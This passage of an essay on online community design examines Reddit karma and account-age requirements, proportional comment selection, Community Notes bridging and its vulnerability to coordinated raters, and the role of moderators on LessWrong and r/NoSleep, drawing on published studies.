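An entry fee would also discourage people from changing names, but it has to be high enough to deter rich cheats. Suppose rich members care a hundred times less about money than poor members do. A fee that outweighs the 1 point a rich member gains by cheating would then take more than 100 points from a poor member. Poor members can expect only about 10 points from taking part, so the fee would keep them out.

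Friedman and Resnick prefer a free, permanent pseudonym that each person can get only once for a given group of communities. People could still use replaceable pseudonyms, but others would distrust anyone who did, so honest members would choose permanent ones. Newcomers with permanent pseudonyms couldn't be returning offenders, so the community could trust them from the start.

The issuer of these names doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. In the paper's analogy, a member writes the chosen name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The issuer recognises the signature, checks that this person hasn't received one of these names before, and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter, which the member can then show to the community. Software can do the same with encryption keys.

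It is hard to establish that each applicant is a different person. The scheme requires everyone to have a digital signature tied to their real identity, and people could still borrow a friend's. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", where people would turn up in person to get one online identity each, but that is a lot to ask of a newcomer who has only one question.

Someone also has to decide how many communities one name should cover. If it covers many, a bad reputation follows its owner to more places, but the owner's other activity can be linked across them too. A member of an Alcoholics Anonymous group may not want their comments there linked to their comments elsewhere. Permanent names would also require communities to decide when to forgive, because someone who behaved badly at fifteen couldn't start again under a new name.

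Many Reddit users open "throwaway" accounts to discuss something private, then abandon them. Guo and Caine (2025), in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, studied 340 communities that published their moderation records in 2019. The odds that moderators or their software would remove a contribution were 71.5 percent higher if it came from a throwaway account.

With this difference, a community that removed 10 percent of contributions from ordinary accounts would remove about 16 percent of those from throwaways. Blocking all throwaways would then stop about five acceptable contributions for every bad one. The estimate is rough, because the data included only 48 removed contributions from throwaways. Guo and Caine identified these accounts by looking for words such as "throwaway", so they would have missed offenders who returned under ordinary-looking names.

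### How Reddit's requirements work

On Reddit, each community's volunteer moderators decide whether to set a karma or account-age requirement. They enforce it with AutoModerator, a program that can check what a post contains and who wrote it. According to r/NewToReddit, a community for beginners, each team can adapt the program to its own needs.

A rule might remove posts by anyone who has both less than 20 karma from comments and an account less than 30 days old. Moderators can also write the rule to remove posts by anyone who meets either condition. Someone who has had a Reddit account for five years but never commented could post under the first version but not under the second.

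AutoModerator can remove a post immediately or flag it for a moderator. Users don't always learn why their post has disappeared, and Reddit's own filters may also have removed it. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Reddit as listing account-age and karma thresholds and "unclear removals" among the "invisible barriers" that new users encounter.

Keeping the karma threshold secret makes it harder for spammers to aim for it. But a spammer with many accounts can work it out by trial and error, while a newcomer with one account may just conclude that the site is broken. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people are more likely to post again after a removal if they consider it fair, and it is hard to judge whether a removal is fair without knowing the rule.

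Typical thresholds are uncertain. Engain's *Fresh Account vs High Karma Aged Account* says large communities commonly require accounts to be at least 60 days old and have 200 to 500 karma. But Engain sells Reddit marketing services and benefits if customers think starting with a new account is difficult.

Public measurements of how much spam these requirements stop, or how many honest people they turn away, are hard to find. CX Today (2026) reports that Reddit blocked 23 million views of spam a day in the second quarter of 2026, but this overall figure doesn't show how much karma or account-age limits contributed.

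Data from Slashdot suggest that even a short waiting period could affect many newcomers. *Follow the (Slash) dot* (Lampe and Johnston, 2005) examined 11,079 accounts opened in late 2004. Among new users who commented, half posted their first comment within 28 minutes of opening an account. A one-day age requirement would have blocked those comments. Some of these users would have waited, but others would probably have lost interest, since most Slashdot discussions were nearly over by the next day.

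### Needing karma to earn karma

A karma requirement can shut out newcomers, because they need karma to post and have to post to earn karma. On Reddit, newcomers can get around this by earning karma in communities that have no requirement. Someone who wants advice on a rare disease, for example, can first collect upvotes for jokes or pictures of cats. But those upvotes show only that the person can please a different audience, and that audience gets posts meant mainly to earn karma.

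Stack Overflow and iFixit have less of a problem because they don't require reputation to ask or answer questions, so new members can earn it by doing what the site is for.

Requirements also create demand for accounts that already meet them. Engain's page promotes old accounts with high karma as a way around the limits on new ones. It describes building karma from nothing as slow, skilled work that the company has practised for more than eight years. Such a business can spread that work over many posts. If earning enough karma takes five hours, that adds 36 seconds per post for a marketer who publishes 500 posts, but the full five hours for a person with a single question.

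Like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, the requirement can therefore exclude people who have little to gain without deterring those who have a lot to gain. Account-age limits have a similar weakness. Nobody can shorten the wait, but a spammer can open a thousand accounts today and use them in two months, while someone with an urgent question can't plan ahead.

### What early feedback does

When AutoModerator removes a newcomer's first post, other members can't upvote it or reply. Lampe and Johnston's study of new Slashdot users gives some idea of how people react to being ignored. Only 16 percent of the new users commented, and 55 percent of those did so only once. People whose first comment received no rating were less likely to comment again than those who got a rating, even a negative one. Among people who did comment again, the median wait was 9.8 hours for those who had received no rating,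 4.2 hours for those rated positively and 50 minutes for those rated negatively.

These figures don't prove that being ignored drives people away. When Lampe and Johnston accounted for how many pages people had viewed and how long they had waited before first commenting, neither ratings nor replies predicted whether they would comment again. Keen readers were more likely to return, whatever happened to their first comment. Some of the people who came back so quickly after a negative rating may have wanted to annoy others.

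The scores of new users' first and second comments had a correlation of only 0.17. A community that judges newcomers by one or two contributions therefore learns little about how their next one will score. Raising the karma requirement gives the community more evidence, but it also worsens the problem that newcomers need karma before they can make the contributions that would earn it.

*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) used Reddit posts from 2020 to compare authors whose posts scored in the top quarter for their community with similar authors whose posts scored in the bottom half. Over the next two weeks, the successful authors' posts scored 57 percent higher than expected from the comparison group. These authors also posted 2.2 percent more often and had 2.6 percent fewer removals per day. The effects on posting and removals were larger for newer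 accounts.

The changes in posting and removals are very small, and upvotes may not have caused them. The researchers matched authors on their earlier record and on common phrases in the post, but not on how good the successful post was. Someone who had just learned what the community liked might have done better even without the upvotes. The study also left out people who hadn't posted in the previous two weeks, so it can't show how beginners respond. The random upvotes on Stack Overflow provide stronger evidence that early approval encourages people to return, though that effect was small too.

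### Guidance while people write

A community can also help newcomers avoid mistakes before they post. Reddit's Post Guidance checks a draft against the moderators' rules and can show a message or block submission. In r/AskReddit, where every title has to be a question, it can prompt the author to add a missing question mark before posting, whereas AutoModerator would remove the post afterwards.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested the feature in 33 communities in 2023. They randomly gave it to about half of the 97,616 people who started writing a post and followed each person for 28 days.

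| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with guidance submitted 13 percent fewer posts, but about 6 percent more of their posts stayed up. AutoModerator removed 35 percent fewer of their contributions, and other users reported their posts 9 percent less often. Their posts received 36 percent more upvotes, although this advantage might shrink if everyone had guidance, because the improved posts would compete with each other.

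Newcomers to a community benefited about as much as people who had visited it recently. But guidance didn't make people more likely to come back. It may have encouraged some by helping them post successfully and discouraged others by making posting harder. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit during the study. The communities had chosen to take part, so other communities may see smaller benefits.

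The trial didn't compare guidance with karma or age limits, which solve a different problem. Guidance helps people who break rules because they don't know them, but a spammer can use the same messages to learn how to get past the filter. Among people in the trial who submitted a post, moderators removed more contributions from those with guidance, possibly because some had used it this way. A community that keeps a karma requirement could still use guidance to tell newcomers about it before they spend an hour writing.

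### Reddit's plan to rely less on karma

In August 2026 Reddit announced that it wanted to improve its systems so that "communities can rely less on things like karma and account age", as Hutchinson reports. It acknowledged that these limits protect communities from spam, but expected better automatic detection to provide more of that protection. Stuff (2026) quotes the company as wanting new users around the world to find relevant communities, understand their rules and make useful contributions.

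*Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Reddit will gradually replace AutoModerator's enforcement tools with guidance for posts and comments, safety filters and Rules Hub, which uses language models to apply communities' rules. Reddit isn't abolishing karma.

Reddit also has a commercial reason to admit newcomers more easily. Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026) reports that the company wants to turn its 500 million weekly users into daily ones. Its shares had fallen despite second-quarter revenue of $805 million, partly because traffic from search engines was unsteady. In June, Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, was aiming for 1 billion users (Birchall, 2026, *Reddit COO targets 1 billion users*). This doesn't make the company's reasons false, but Reddit profits from extra activity while unpaid moderators handle much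 of the spam that gets through.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, better detection can replace some distrust of newcomers. If software stopped 80 percent of cheating before it did any harm, the expected gain from cheating would fall from 1 point to 0.2. Established members would then need to demand dues in only about 12 percent of rounds instead of 58. But software that blocked honest newcomers by mistake would replace one invisible barrier with another. Reddit could test this approach by lifting the karma and age limits for a random half of new accounts in communities that agree, then publishing how much spam got through and how many newcomers stayed.

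## Minority views and proportional selection

A newcomer who meets a karma requirement can post, but may still find few readers if most voters have different tastes. In the earlier example of 100 members, 60 upvoted one set of ten comments and the other 40 upvoted a different ten, and the first set took all ten places on the page. Ranking by the Wilson bound would produce the same page, because 60 upvotes are stronger evidence than 40.

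### Downvotes and hidden comments

If the page had twenty places, the forty would see their comments in the lower half. They could lose even those places if some members of each group also downvoted the other group's comments and the site hid anything with a score below zero.

| Members who downvote the other group's comments | Score of the larger group's comments | Score of the smaller group's comments |
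|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| Half | 40 | 10 |
| All | 20 | −20 (hidden) |

Both groups vote in the same way, but only the smaller group's comments disappear, once more than two thirds of the sixty members of the larger group downvote them. Smaller minorities are much easier to hide. A comment that ten of the 100 members upvote falls below zero if just eleven of the other ninety downvote it.

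Votes can favour the larger group even in a community meant for dissent. For *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion*, Eom, Hoang and Oei (2019) spent three months observing a Reddit community for unpopular opinions and interviewed ten of its members, including three moderators. Some interviewees complained that opinions they considered popular got the most upvotes. One moderator said that most users were young white men and that the front page reflected their views, which were still unpopular elsewhere. Another member thought that many posts expressed the conservative views of older generations. These are impressions from a few people, and the researchers didn't count which posts reached the front page.

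### Justified representation

Justified representation applies to every group of at least n/k members who all approve of the same comment, where n is the number of members and k is the number of comments chosen. At least one member of each such group must approve of a chosen comment. In the example, n/k is ten, so the group of forty qualifies. Giving them one place satisfies the rule, although their share of the membership would suggest four.

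A divided minority can even do better under this rule than a united one. If the forty consisted of four groups of ten, each with its own favourite comments, every group would qualify separately and they would get four places in total.

Extended justified representation corrects this. *The Degree of (Extended) Justified Representation and Its Optimization* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) defines it for groups that deserve several places. If at least ℓ × n/k members all approve the same ℓ or more comments, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ of the chosen comments. The forty qualify with ℓ = 4 and the sixty with ℓ = 6. Since everyone in each group approves the same comments, the page must contain exactly six from the larger group and four from the smaller.

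A simple procedure achieves ordinary justified representation. The software picks the comment with the most upvotes, sets aside everyone who upvoted it, and counts again among the remaining members. In the example, the first pick satisfies the sixty and the second satisfies the forty, so the site can fill the other eight places with any comments.

The procedure never leaves out a group of n/k members who agree on a comment. If it did, that comment would have been available in every round, so every pick would have had at least n/k new supporters. After k rounds, the software would have set aside all n members, so nobody would remain to form the group.

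A site can get the six-to-four split by using proportional approval voting. A member's first approved comment on the page counts as 1 point, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and the site picks the page with the most points. The larger group's six comments add 60, 30, 20, 15, 12 and 10 points, and the smaller group's four add 40, 20, 13.3 and 10. A seventh comment for the larger group would add only 8.6 points, less than the 10 from the smaller group's fourth.

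Even the extended rule can leave some readers without any comment they upvoted. Tao and colleagues give an example with nine readers and three places on the page. Six readers upvote the same three comments. Three other comments have only five upvotes each, but every reader upvoted at least one of them. Both sets satisfy the extended rule, but three of the nine readers upvoted nothing in the more popular set. Tao and colleagues suggest counting the members of each qualifying group who have an approved comment on the page, and choosing comments that make the smallest count as large as possible. They prove that no fast method can come close to the best result in every case, unless a large class of problems thought to be hard turns out to be easy.

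### What representation costs

Giving places to a minority usually lowers the page's total score. In the example, the ten most popular comments have 600 upvotes between them. Replacing one with a comment the forty like lowers the total to 580, or by about 3 percent. The six-to-four split lowers it to 520, or by about 13 percent.

Revel and colleagues used real comments to measure how much scores fall when a selection must satisfy justified representation. The comments came from two sessions of about 300 people each on Remesh, a service that governments and companies use to collect opinions. Participants discussed campus protests and the right to assemble. For each of ten questions, the researchers chose eight comments by each of three scores, first without requiring justified representation and then with it.

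The first score was the number of people who approved a comment. The second was the lowest of its approval rates among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The third came from software that rates qualities such as curiosity and respect in the text. The last column shows how much the requirement reduced the total score on average.

| Score | People with no approved comment, before | After | Questions that already met the requirement | Cost |
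|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 | 5% |
| Lowest approval among the political groups | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 | 6% |
| Software's rating of the text | 4% | 2% | 10 of 10 | 15% |

The loss in score was small because one or two comments were enough to satisfy every qualifying group, which left at least six of the eight places for the highest-scoring comments. The 15 percent loss was avoidable because the eight comments that the software rated highest already met the requirement. An exact search would have kept those eight, whereas the researchers' procedure picks widely approved comments first without looking at their ratings.

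The procedure also improved representation for all three political groups on every question when the researchers ranked by either kind of approval, and it didn't use anyone's political views to decide who deserved a place. This helps in practice because sites often don't know their members' politics or religion, and the groups that matter in a discussion of a city budget differ from those in a discussion of basketball.

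In the worst case, requiring representation can lower the score far more. Revel and colleagues define the "price of representation" as the best possible score divided by the best score of any selection that meets the requirement. For a page of k comments, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to √k when the score is the number of approvals. When the score is the lowest approval rate among groups, the worst-case ratio is k, so a page of ten comments might keep only a tenth of its score. When software scores comments from their text alone, the ratio has no upper limit, because the software may give almost no points to the only comments that some group likes.

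These extremes require unusual patterns of opinion. If the members fall into γ groups, and everyone in a group approves at least one comment in common, the price is at most

k/(k − γ)

If a page has k places for comments and readers fall into γ groups, the site can reserve one place for each group and give the other k − γ to the highest-scoring comments. With eight places and two groups, the page therefore keeps at least three quarters of its best possible score.

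Participants in the Remesh sessions voted on only a few comments each. Remesh estimated how likely each person was to agree with the rest, and Revel and colleagues counted a probability above one half as approval. If those estimates are wrong, some people who seem represented aren't. The researchers also reordered old comments without showing anyone the new order, so they couldn't see whether people would have read, voted or replied differently.

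A forum would also have to decide who counts as a voter. If every registered member counts, a group of regulars may be too small to qualify for a place. But if only the people who opened the thread count, everyone who arrived from a hostile link has a claim to a place.

### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking, another approach to divided communities, favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Meta has adopted the same core method.

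Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe that method. Some of them work on Community Notes at X. The ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the software predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating across the system and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is large when the two match. Approval that these terms don't explain goes into iₙ, the note's helpfulness score.

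The software infers people's viewpoints from the ratings alone. It chooses all these numbers together to make its predictions fit the actual ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoints. On X, the resulting scale mostly runs between political left and right. The software also penalises large numbers, five times more heavily for iₙ than for the viewpoints, so where shared politics can explain approval, it attributes the approval to that rather than to a high iₙ.

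X normally publishes a note only if iₙ is above 0.40. Suppose raters on the left have a viewpoint of −0.5 and those on the right +0.5, and that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.34 for everyone. If we ignore the penalties, iₙ is then the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.34.

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Overall approval | iₙ | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
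| First note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.16 | No |
| Second note | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.56 | Yes |

Both notes have 90 helpful ratings out of 100. In this simplified case, the size of each side makes no difference, so the 90 people on the left can't outvote the 10 on the right. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

Each side can therefore block a note, and the side with fewer raters needs fewer people to do it. If 81 of 90 raters on the left and 9 of 10 on the right find a note helpful, its score is 0.56. If four of those nine on the right change their ratings to "not helpful", the score falls to 0.36 and X won't publish the note, though 86 of the 100 raters still find it helpful.

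### Earning the right to rate and write

Community Notes has its own form of karma. When Twitter introduced this system in 2022, new contributors started with a Rating Impact of zero. They gained points by recognising which notes would end up as Helpful or Not Helpful, and could write notes once they had five points. Contributors who repeatedly wrote notes that others judged unhelpful could temporarily lose the right to write more.

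A second score decides whether a person's ratings count in the final calculation. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula as

(s − 10h)/t

where t is the number of valid ratings the person has made and s is how many of them matched the note's final status. The number h counts abusive notes that the person rated helpful. A rating is valid only if it came within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the rater could have known the outcome. Contributors need a score of at least 0.66 and at least ten ratings in total. Someone who matched 15 outcomes out of 20 scores 0.75 and passes, but a single abusive note rated helpful would reduce that to 0.25.

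Unlike forum karma, this score measures how people vote rather than how well they write. But it compares their votes with the system's own verdicts, so if someone often disagrees with the shared judgement of both sides, their votes stop counting, even if they are right. Most notes never reach a verdict, and votes on those notes don't affect the score, which protects many dissenters.

### Few notes and slow ones

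By January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million notes on X. According to Selvam and colleagues, only 7.9 percent had the status Helpful, while 88.1 percent still needed more ratings. About 60 percent of all ratings were "helpful", so the low share wasn't due to harsh raters. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the share of notes that reached Helpful fell from 13.1 percent in March 2024 to 8.2 percent in May 2025.

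Many known falsehoods appear without a note. In October 2026 the company NewsGuard found that 93.1 percent of the false claims about the US midterm elections that it examined on X had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Meta's version on Instagram covered 3 percent of the posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Some of these posts may never have had a proposed note, so bridging may not be responsible for the whole gap. But Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74 percent of misleading posts with accurate proposed notes never displayed them.

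A shortage of raters explains part of this. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that people and programs submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35 percent. Total ratings therefore rose by only about 3 percent.

AI programs now write many of the notes, but human raters still judge them. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), 59 percent of the posts with a helpful note had at least one helpful note by an AI writer. More AI writers can't solve a shortage of ratings, and may leave each note with fewer of them.

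Simulations by Truong and colleagues also suggest that missing ratings matter. When all 2,000 simulated raters judged all 2,000 notes, the software missed only 1.3 percent of the notes it should have published. With as few ratings per note as on X, it usually missed more than 40 percent. The two sets of simulations also differed in how much the notes varied in quality, so the missing ratings may not explain the whole difference.

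Notes are often published too late to reach most of a post's readers. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes took a median of 6.2 hours after being written to reach Helpful status, and an average of 21.7 hours because some took far longer. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) measured a median of 10.4 hours before the first note was written and another 7.2 before it got a verdict. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) puts the average time to publication at 15 hours, by which point a post has typically reached 80 percent of its audience.

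Low publication rates may also drive writers away. The same review cites a finding that publishing a first-time author's note makes the author 5 percent more likely to stay. Truong and colleagues report that 63 percent of new authors were still active after six months in early 2023, but only 44 percent in late 2024.

### Faking and blocking agreement

A bridging system is harder to cheat than a simple count of upvotes, because a hundred fake accounts with the same viewpoint add little. But the system infers each account's viewpoint from its ratings, so a coordinated group can pretend to disagree. Selvam and colleagues found in simulations that such groups could get up to about a tenth of lower-scoring notes past the publication threshold. They tested only the core model, without X's other defences against coordinated rating.

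In response, X added a check based on ratings it requests from contributors. The software recalculates a note's score from these ratings alone and doesn't publish the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so they need many more accounts. The check may also delay honest notes until they receive enough requested ratings.

Blocking a good note may be easier than publishing a bad one. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated group of about 20 percent of raters could suppress every helpful note with a particular political slant without affecting other notes. In a polarised population, as few as 5 percent could be enough. The filter for unreliable raters failed once there were enough bad raters to change the verdicts it used to judge them.

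People have tried this on the real system. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that became Helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. The operator of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost its status after about a day. It might have lost its status anyway, since publication brings a note more readers and ratings. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals on that channel and another.

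### When bridging and proportionality conflict

Bridging favors comments that opposed groups both like, while a proportional rule gives each group a place for what it likes, even if other groups don't. In the example of the sixty and the forty, no comment has support from both groups, so all twenty tie at zero when the site ranks each comment by the lower of its approval rates in the two groups. If 12 of the sixty and 8 of the forty also upvoted a mild joke, it would rank first, though 80 of the 100 members didn't upvote it.

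Revel and colleagues construct a case in which the two aims conflict. Twelve members are split into two groups of six, and the page has room for three of five comments.

| Comment | Upvotes from the first group | Upvotes from the second group | Total | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1 each | 1 each | 2 each | 1/6 |

The same two people upvoted comments 3, 4 and 5. Ranking by the lower approval rate selects these three, so the other ten members see nothing they upvoted. Justified representation requires a place for every group of four who agree, so the page must include comments 1 and 2. That leaves one place for comment 3, 4 or 5, and the page's total bridging score falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Bridging is meant to improve on plain vote counting, but here it represents people worse, because vote counting would also have picked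 comments 1 and 2.

A publication threshold like that of Community Notes would keep comments 3, 4 and 5 off the page, because too few people on either side like them. But it would also reject comments 1 and 2, leaving the page empty. Showing nothing is acceptable for notes, since most posts don't need one, but a discussion page has to show something.

The choice should depend on what the page is for. A note under someone else's post is more convincing if people on both sides accept it, and readers need only one note. In a discussion, members also need to know what the other side thinks, including views they reject. Revel and colleagues compare using bridging in a discussion to showing Celtics and Knicks fans mainly posts about Kadeem Allen, a basketball player who had been on both teams. A site can also combine the methods, as in the Remesh test, by first choosing comments that satisfy every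 large group and then filling the remaining places with comments that bridge them.

### Minorities that don't deserve a place

One objection to proportional rules is that some minorities shouldn't be represented. Spammers are the clearest case. Suppose 100 genuine members share a page of ten comments, and a spammer adds twelve accounts that upvote only one advertisement. The advertisement is then entitled to a place, because 12 is more than a tenth of 112. Under plain vote counting, its twelve upvotes would rank it far below comments with 40 or 60.

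The same applies to real people who enjoy cruelty. Justified representation is based only on approvals, so ten members who upvote an insult qualify for a place even if the other ninety downvote it. The rule also becomes more permissive as the page gets longer. With 50 places for 100 members, any two people who agree on a comment qualify. A site would therefore do better to apply the rule only to the first few places.

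Bridging keeps out most spam and abuse, since neither side likes them. But it also keeps out sincere minority opinions, because it uses only ratings, and a view that few people share can get the same pattern of ratings as spam. A site that wants to represent sincere minorities therefore has to remove spam and abuse before it divides up the places. Downvotes can't reliably identify them, since members also downvote opinions they disagree with, so someone has to read the posts and decide.

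## Moderators compared with votes and karma

Most forums that count votes also have moderators, such as volunteers on Reddit and the site's own team on LessWrong. A community therefore mainly has to decide what to leave to votes and who can overrule them.

### Powers that votes lack

Downvotes move a comment down the page or collapse it, but anyone can still click to read it, and its author can keep posting. A moderator can remove the comment and ban its author. This difference matters much more for a comment that reveals someone's home address than for a dull joke.

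Moderators can also uphold a standard that most readers wouldn't enforce themselves. r/NoSleep, a Reddit community for horror stories, requires everyone to act as if the stories are true, so commenters may not ask whether a story really happened or even compliment the author. *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016) quotes a moderator who felt like "a real jerk" for enforcing this rule against friendly people. Elsewhere on Reddit, the same compliments would probably get upvotes.

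A moderator can tell an author which rule a post broke, whereas a score of −6 could mean that the post was false, rude or off topic. One r/NoSleep member said a moderator's interventions had taught her how to navigate the community.

Moderators can also investigate votes. LessWrong keeps votes anonymous even from its administrators unless they suspect mass downvoting, fake accounts or other extreme abuse. The site's chief moderator, Oliver Habryka, explains this policy in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*.

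Moderators don't always use these powers. In *What's with all the bans recently*, a LessWrong member complains that he asked the moderators for examples of what he had done wrong and got none. One moderator says that people they restrict by hand probably see no explanation when they try to comment. Habryka replies that the site owes explanations to established members but mostly not to new ones. He had spent hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback and found that it rarely helped much, especially the second or third time. He also avoids precise rules, because people push right up against them, and relies on something closer to case law.

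### The case for excluding people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, argues that good communities usually die because nobody is willing to defend them. Someone starts posting foolish comments, and other members feel obliged to reply, especially if the comments are just articulate enough to need an answer. These exchanges take over the discussion. The members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave first, which makes the community less attractive to others like them. Each step is small, so a moderator who waits for an undeniable offence acts too late. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* recommends the argument as background to the site's approach to moderation.

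Suppose 100 members each write one comment a day and a newcomer writes ten bad ones, which make up 9 percent of the total. If the ten most demanding members then leave, the share rises to 10 percent. If ten more leave because of that, it rises to 11 percent. The forum has now lost twenty members, when it could have lost only the newcomer by banning them on the first day.

Downvotes could also stop this, if they hid the ten comments before the demanding members saw them. Yudkowsky accepts that and urges LessWrong's members to downvote with less hesitation. He guesses that when someone wants to downvote a comment as poor but worries about censorship, the comment is poor nine times out of ten. His argument therefore supports exclusion by voters as well as by moderators.

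Habryka argues that voting may not be enough, because authors can misread the scores on comments. On LessWrong, a critical question under a post usually gets upvotes, because readers seldom downvote questions. Fewer people vote on each further reply. About three levels down, nearly all the votes come from the moderators and a few very active members whose votes count for more. An author may well mistake the resulting score for the opinion of the whole site. Habryka considers it the moderators' job to notice such patterns.

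Voters also judge comments one at a time. Habryka estimates that a satisfactory answer to a critical comment takes about five times as long to write as the comment. A persistent critic can therefore wear authors out without writing anything that clearly deserves a downvote. Habryka says he spent around a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to change one prolific commenter's behavior before banning him for three years.

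This is a moderator's account of his own decision, and others dispute it. *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* argues that the ban contradicts LessWrong's stated values, and that nobody is better than Achmiz at exposing a lack of rigour. Habryka reports that people described the site's culture to him both as one that forces you to get your arguments together and as one in which posting is unrewarding, and he thinks both descriptions are right. More votes would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides want different things from a forum.

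### How moderation makes reputation work

A mathematical model in Chen, Xu and Whinston's *Moderated Online Communities and User-Generated Content* (2009) supports the idea that karma needs moderators. The model has two types of author. Dedicated authors always post their true opinions, some of which are useful, while opportunists write a useful comment only if it brings enough readers to justify the effort.

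Moderators check a share α of all comments at once. Comments that pass get the largest possible audience, and those that fail get none. Readers judge the remaining comments by their authors' reputations, which are good if the author's last comment was useful and bad if it wasn't. Opportunists make the effort when

α + β(v₁ − v₀) ≥ c

Here v₁ and v₀ are the total benefits an author can expect with a good and a bad reputation, β is the weight the author gives to the future, and c is the burden of the effort. A full audience for one comment counts as 1.

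Suppose half the authors are dedicated, half of what they write is useful, β is 0.9 and c is 0.6. If reputation made no difference, moderators would have to check 60 percent of comments to make effort worthwhile. With reputation, checking 43 percent is enough. If moderators checked nothing, a good reputation would contribute only 0.3, half of what is needed, so karma reduces moderators' work in this example but can't replace them.

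The model also shows a risk in trusting well-regarded members. If moderators check authors with bad reputations more often than others, opportunists may work to earn a good reputation, coast on it until they lose it, and start again, so comments from authors with good reputations can be worse on average than those from authors with bad ones. Even so, Chen and colleagues find that when moderators' time is expensive, it is best to check either everyone equally or only the authors with bad reputations. These results describe an imaginary forum, and the basic version of the model assumes that moderators never misjudge a comment.

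### Who checks the moderators?

The main objection to strong moderators is that members usually can't remove them. Whoever starts a community typically appoints its first moderators and controls the software, and members can't change that by downvoting. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) points out that people have long used centralised power to suppress views they dislike, and suggests letting members elect the people who select content.

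*Discourse Norms* argues that a forum meant as a civic or public space must hold its moderators to a higher standard. If it bans some kinds of content outright, it should say clearly beforehand which ones. This requirement conflicts with Habryka's preference for case law. Precise rules help people who exploit loopholes, but vague rules leave honest members unsure what they may say and give them little to cite when they think a moderator has been unfair.

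Yudkowsky points out that anyone can walk away, and thinks that a community with truly abusive moderators is probably not worth saving. Leaving is easy for a newcomer, but a member of ten years loses an audience, a reputation and perhaps contact with most of the people who share an unusual interest. The threat of leaving restrains moderators only if they mind losing that person. Once the critics have gone, the people who remain will mostly approve of the moderators, so their approval is weak evidence that the moderators were right.

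LessWrong relies partly on its moderators' self-restraint. Habryka says he sets himself a higher standard for restricting people who disagree with him, but he also judges whether he has met it. The member who complained about the lack of reasons went through the list of restricted accounts, expecting most to belong to people less worried about AI than the moderators, but found plenty from both camps. That is mildly reassuring about bias on this subject, although he worked quickly and knew only what was public.

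Replacing moderators with karma wouldn't remove concentrated power. He et al. note that communities already follow the taste of their most active voters, whom they never chose. He et al. prefer naming the people in charge, so that members can see who they are and argue about it. I find this a persuasive argument for openness, but naming the people in charge doesn't give members a way to replace them.

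### r/NoSleep and its surge of newcomers

On May 7, 2014, Reddit began subscribing every new user to r/NoSleep automatically. The community had taken four years to reach 240,000 subscribers, and it doubled in less than a month. Many of the newcomers didn't know they were supposed to treat the stories as true.

People who remember Usenet call this kind of influx an "Eternal September". New university students used to annoy the regulars every September until they learned how to behave. In 1994 the internet provider America Online gave its customers access to Usenet, and from then on newcomers arrived all year.

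Kiene and colleagues interviewed 12 people from r/NoSleep, including four moderators, who thought the community had come through well. They traced this to three things that worked together:

- About a dozen moderators enforced the rules strictly and consistently. They used a private Reddit community to agree on announcements and present a united front.
- Ordinary members downvoted comments that broke the rules until Reddit hid them, and reported them to the moderators.
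- Software caught simple violations, reminded people of the rules inside the comment box, and limited each author to one story every 24 hours.

Voting and moderation each made up for a weakness in the other. Members could downvote a comment out of sight before any moderator was awake, so moderators didn't always have to act quickly. But the members were enforcing a standard that moderators had spelled out and defended. By June there were about as many new subscribers as old ones, and without the moderators' work the newcomers would have outvoted that standard.

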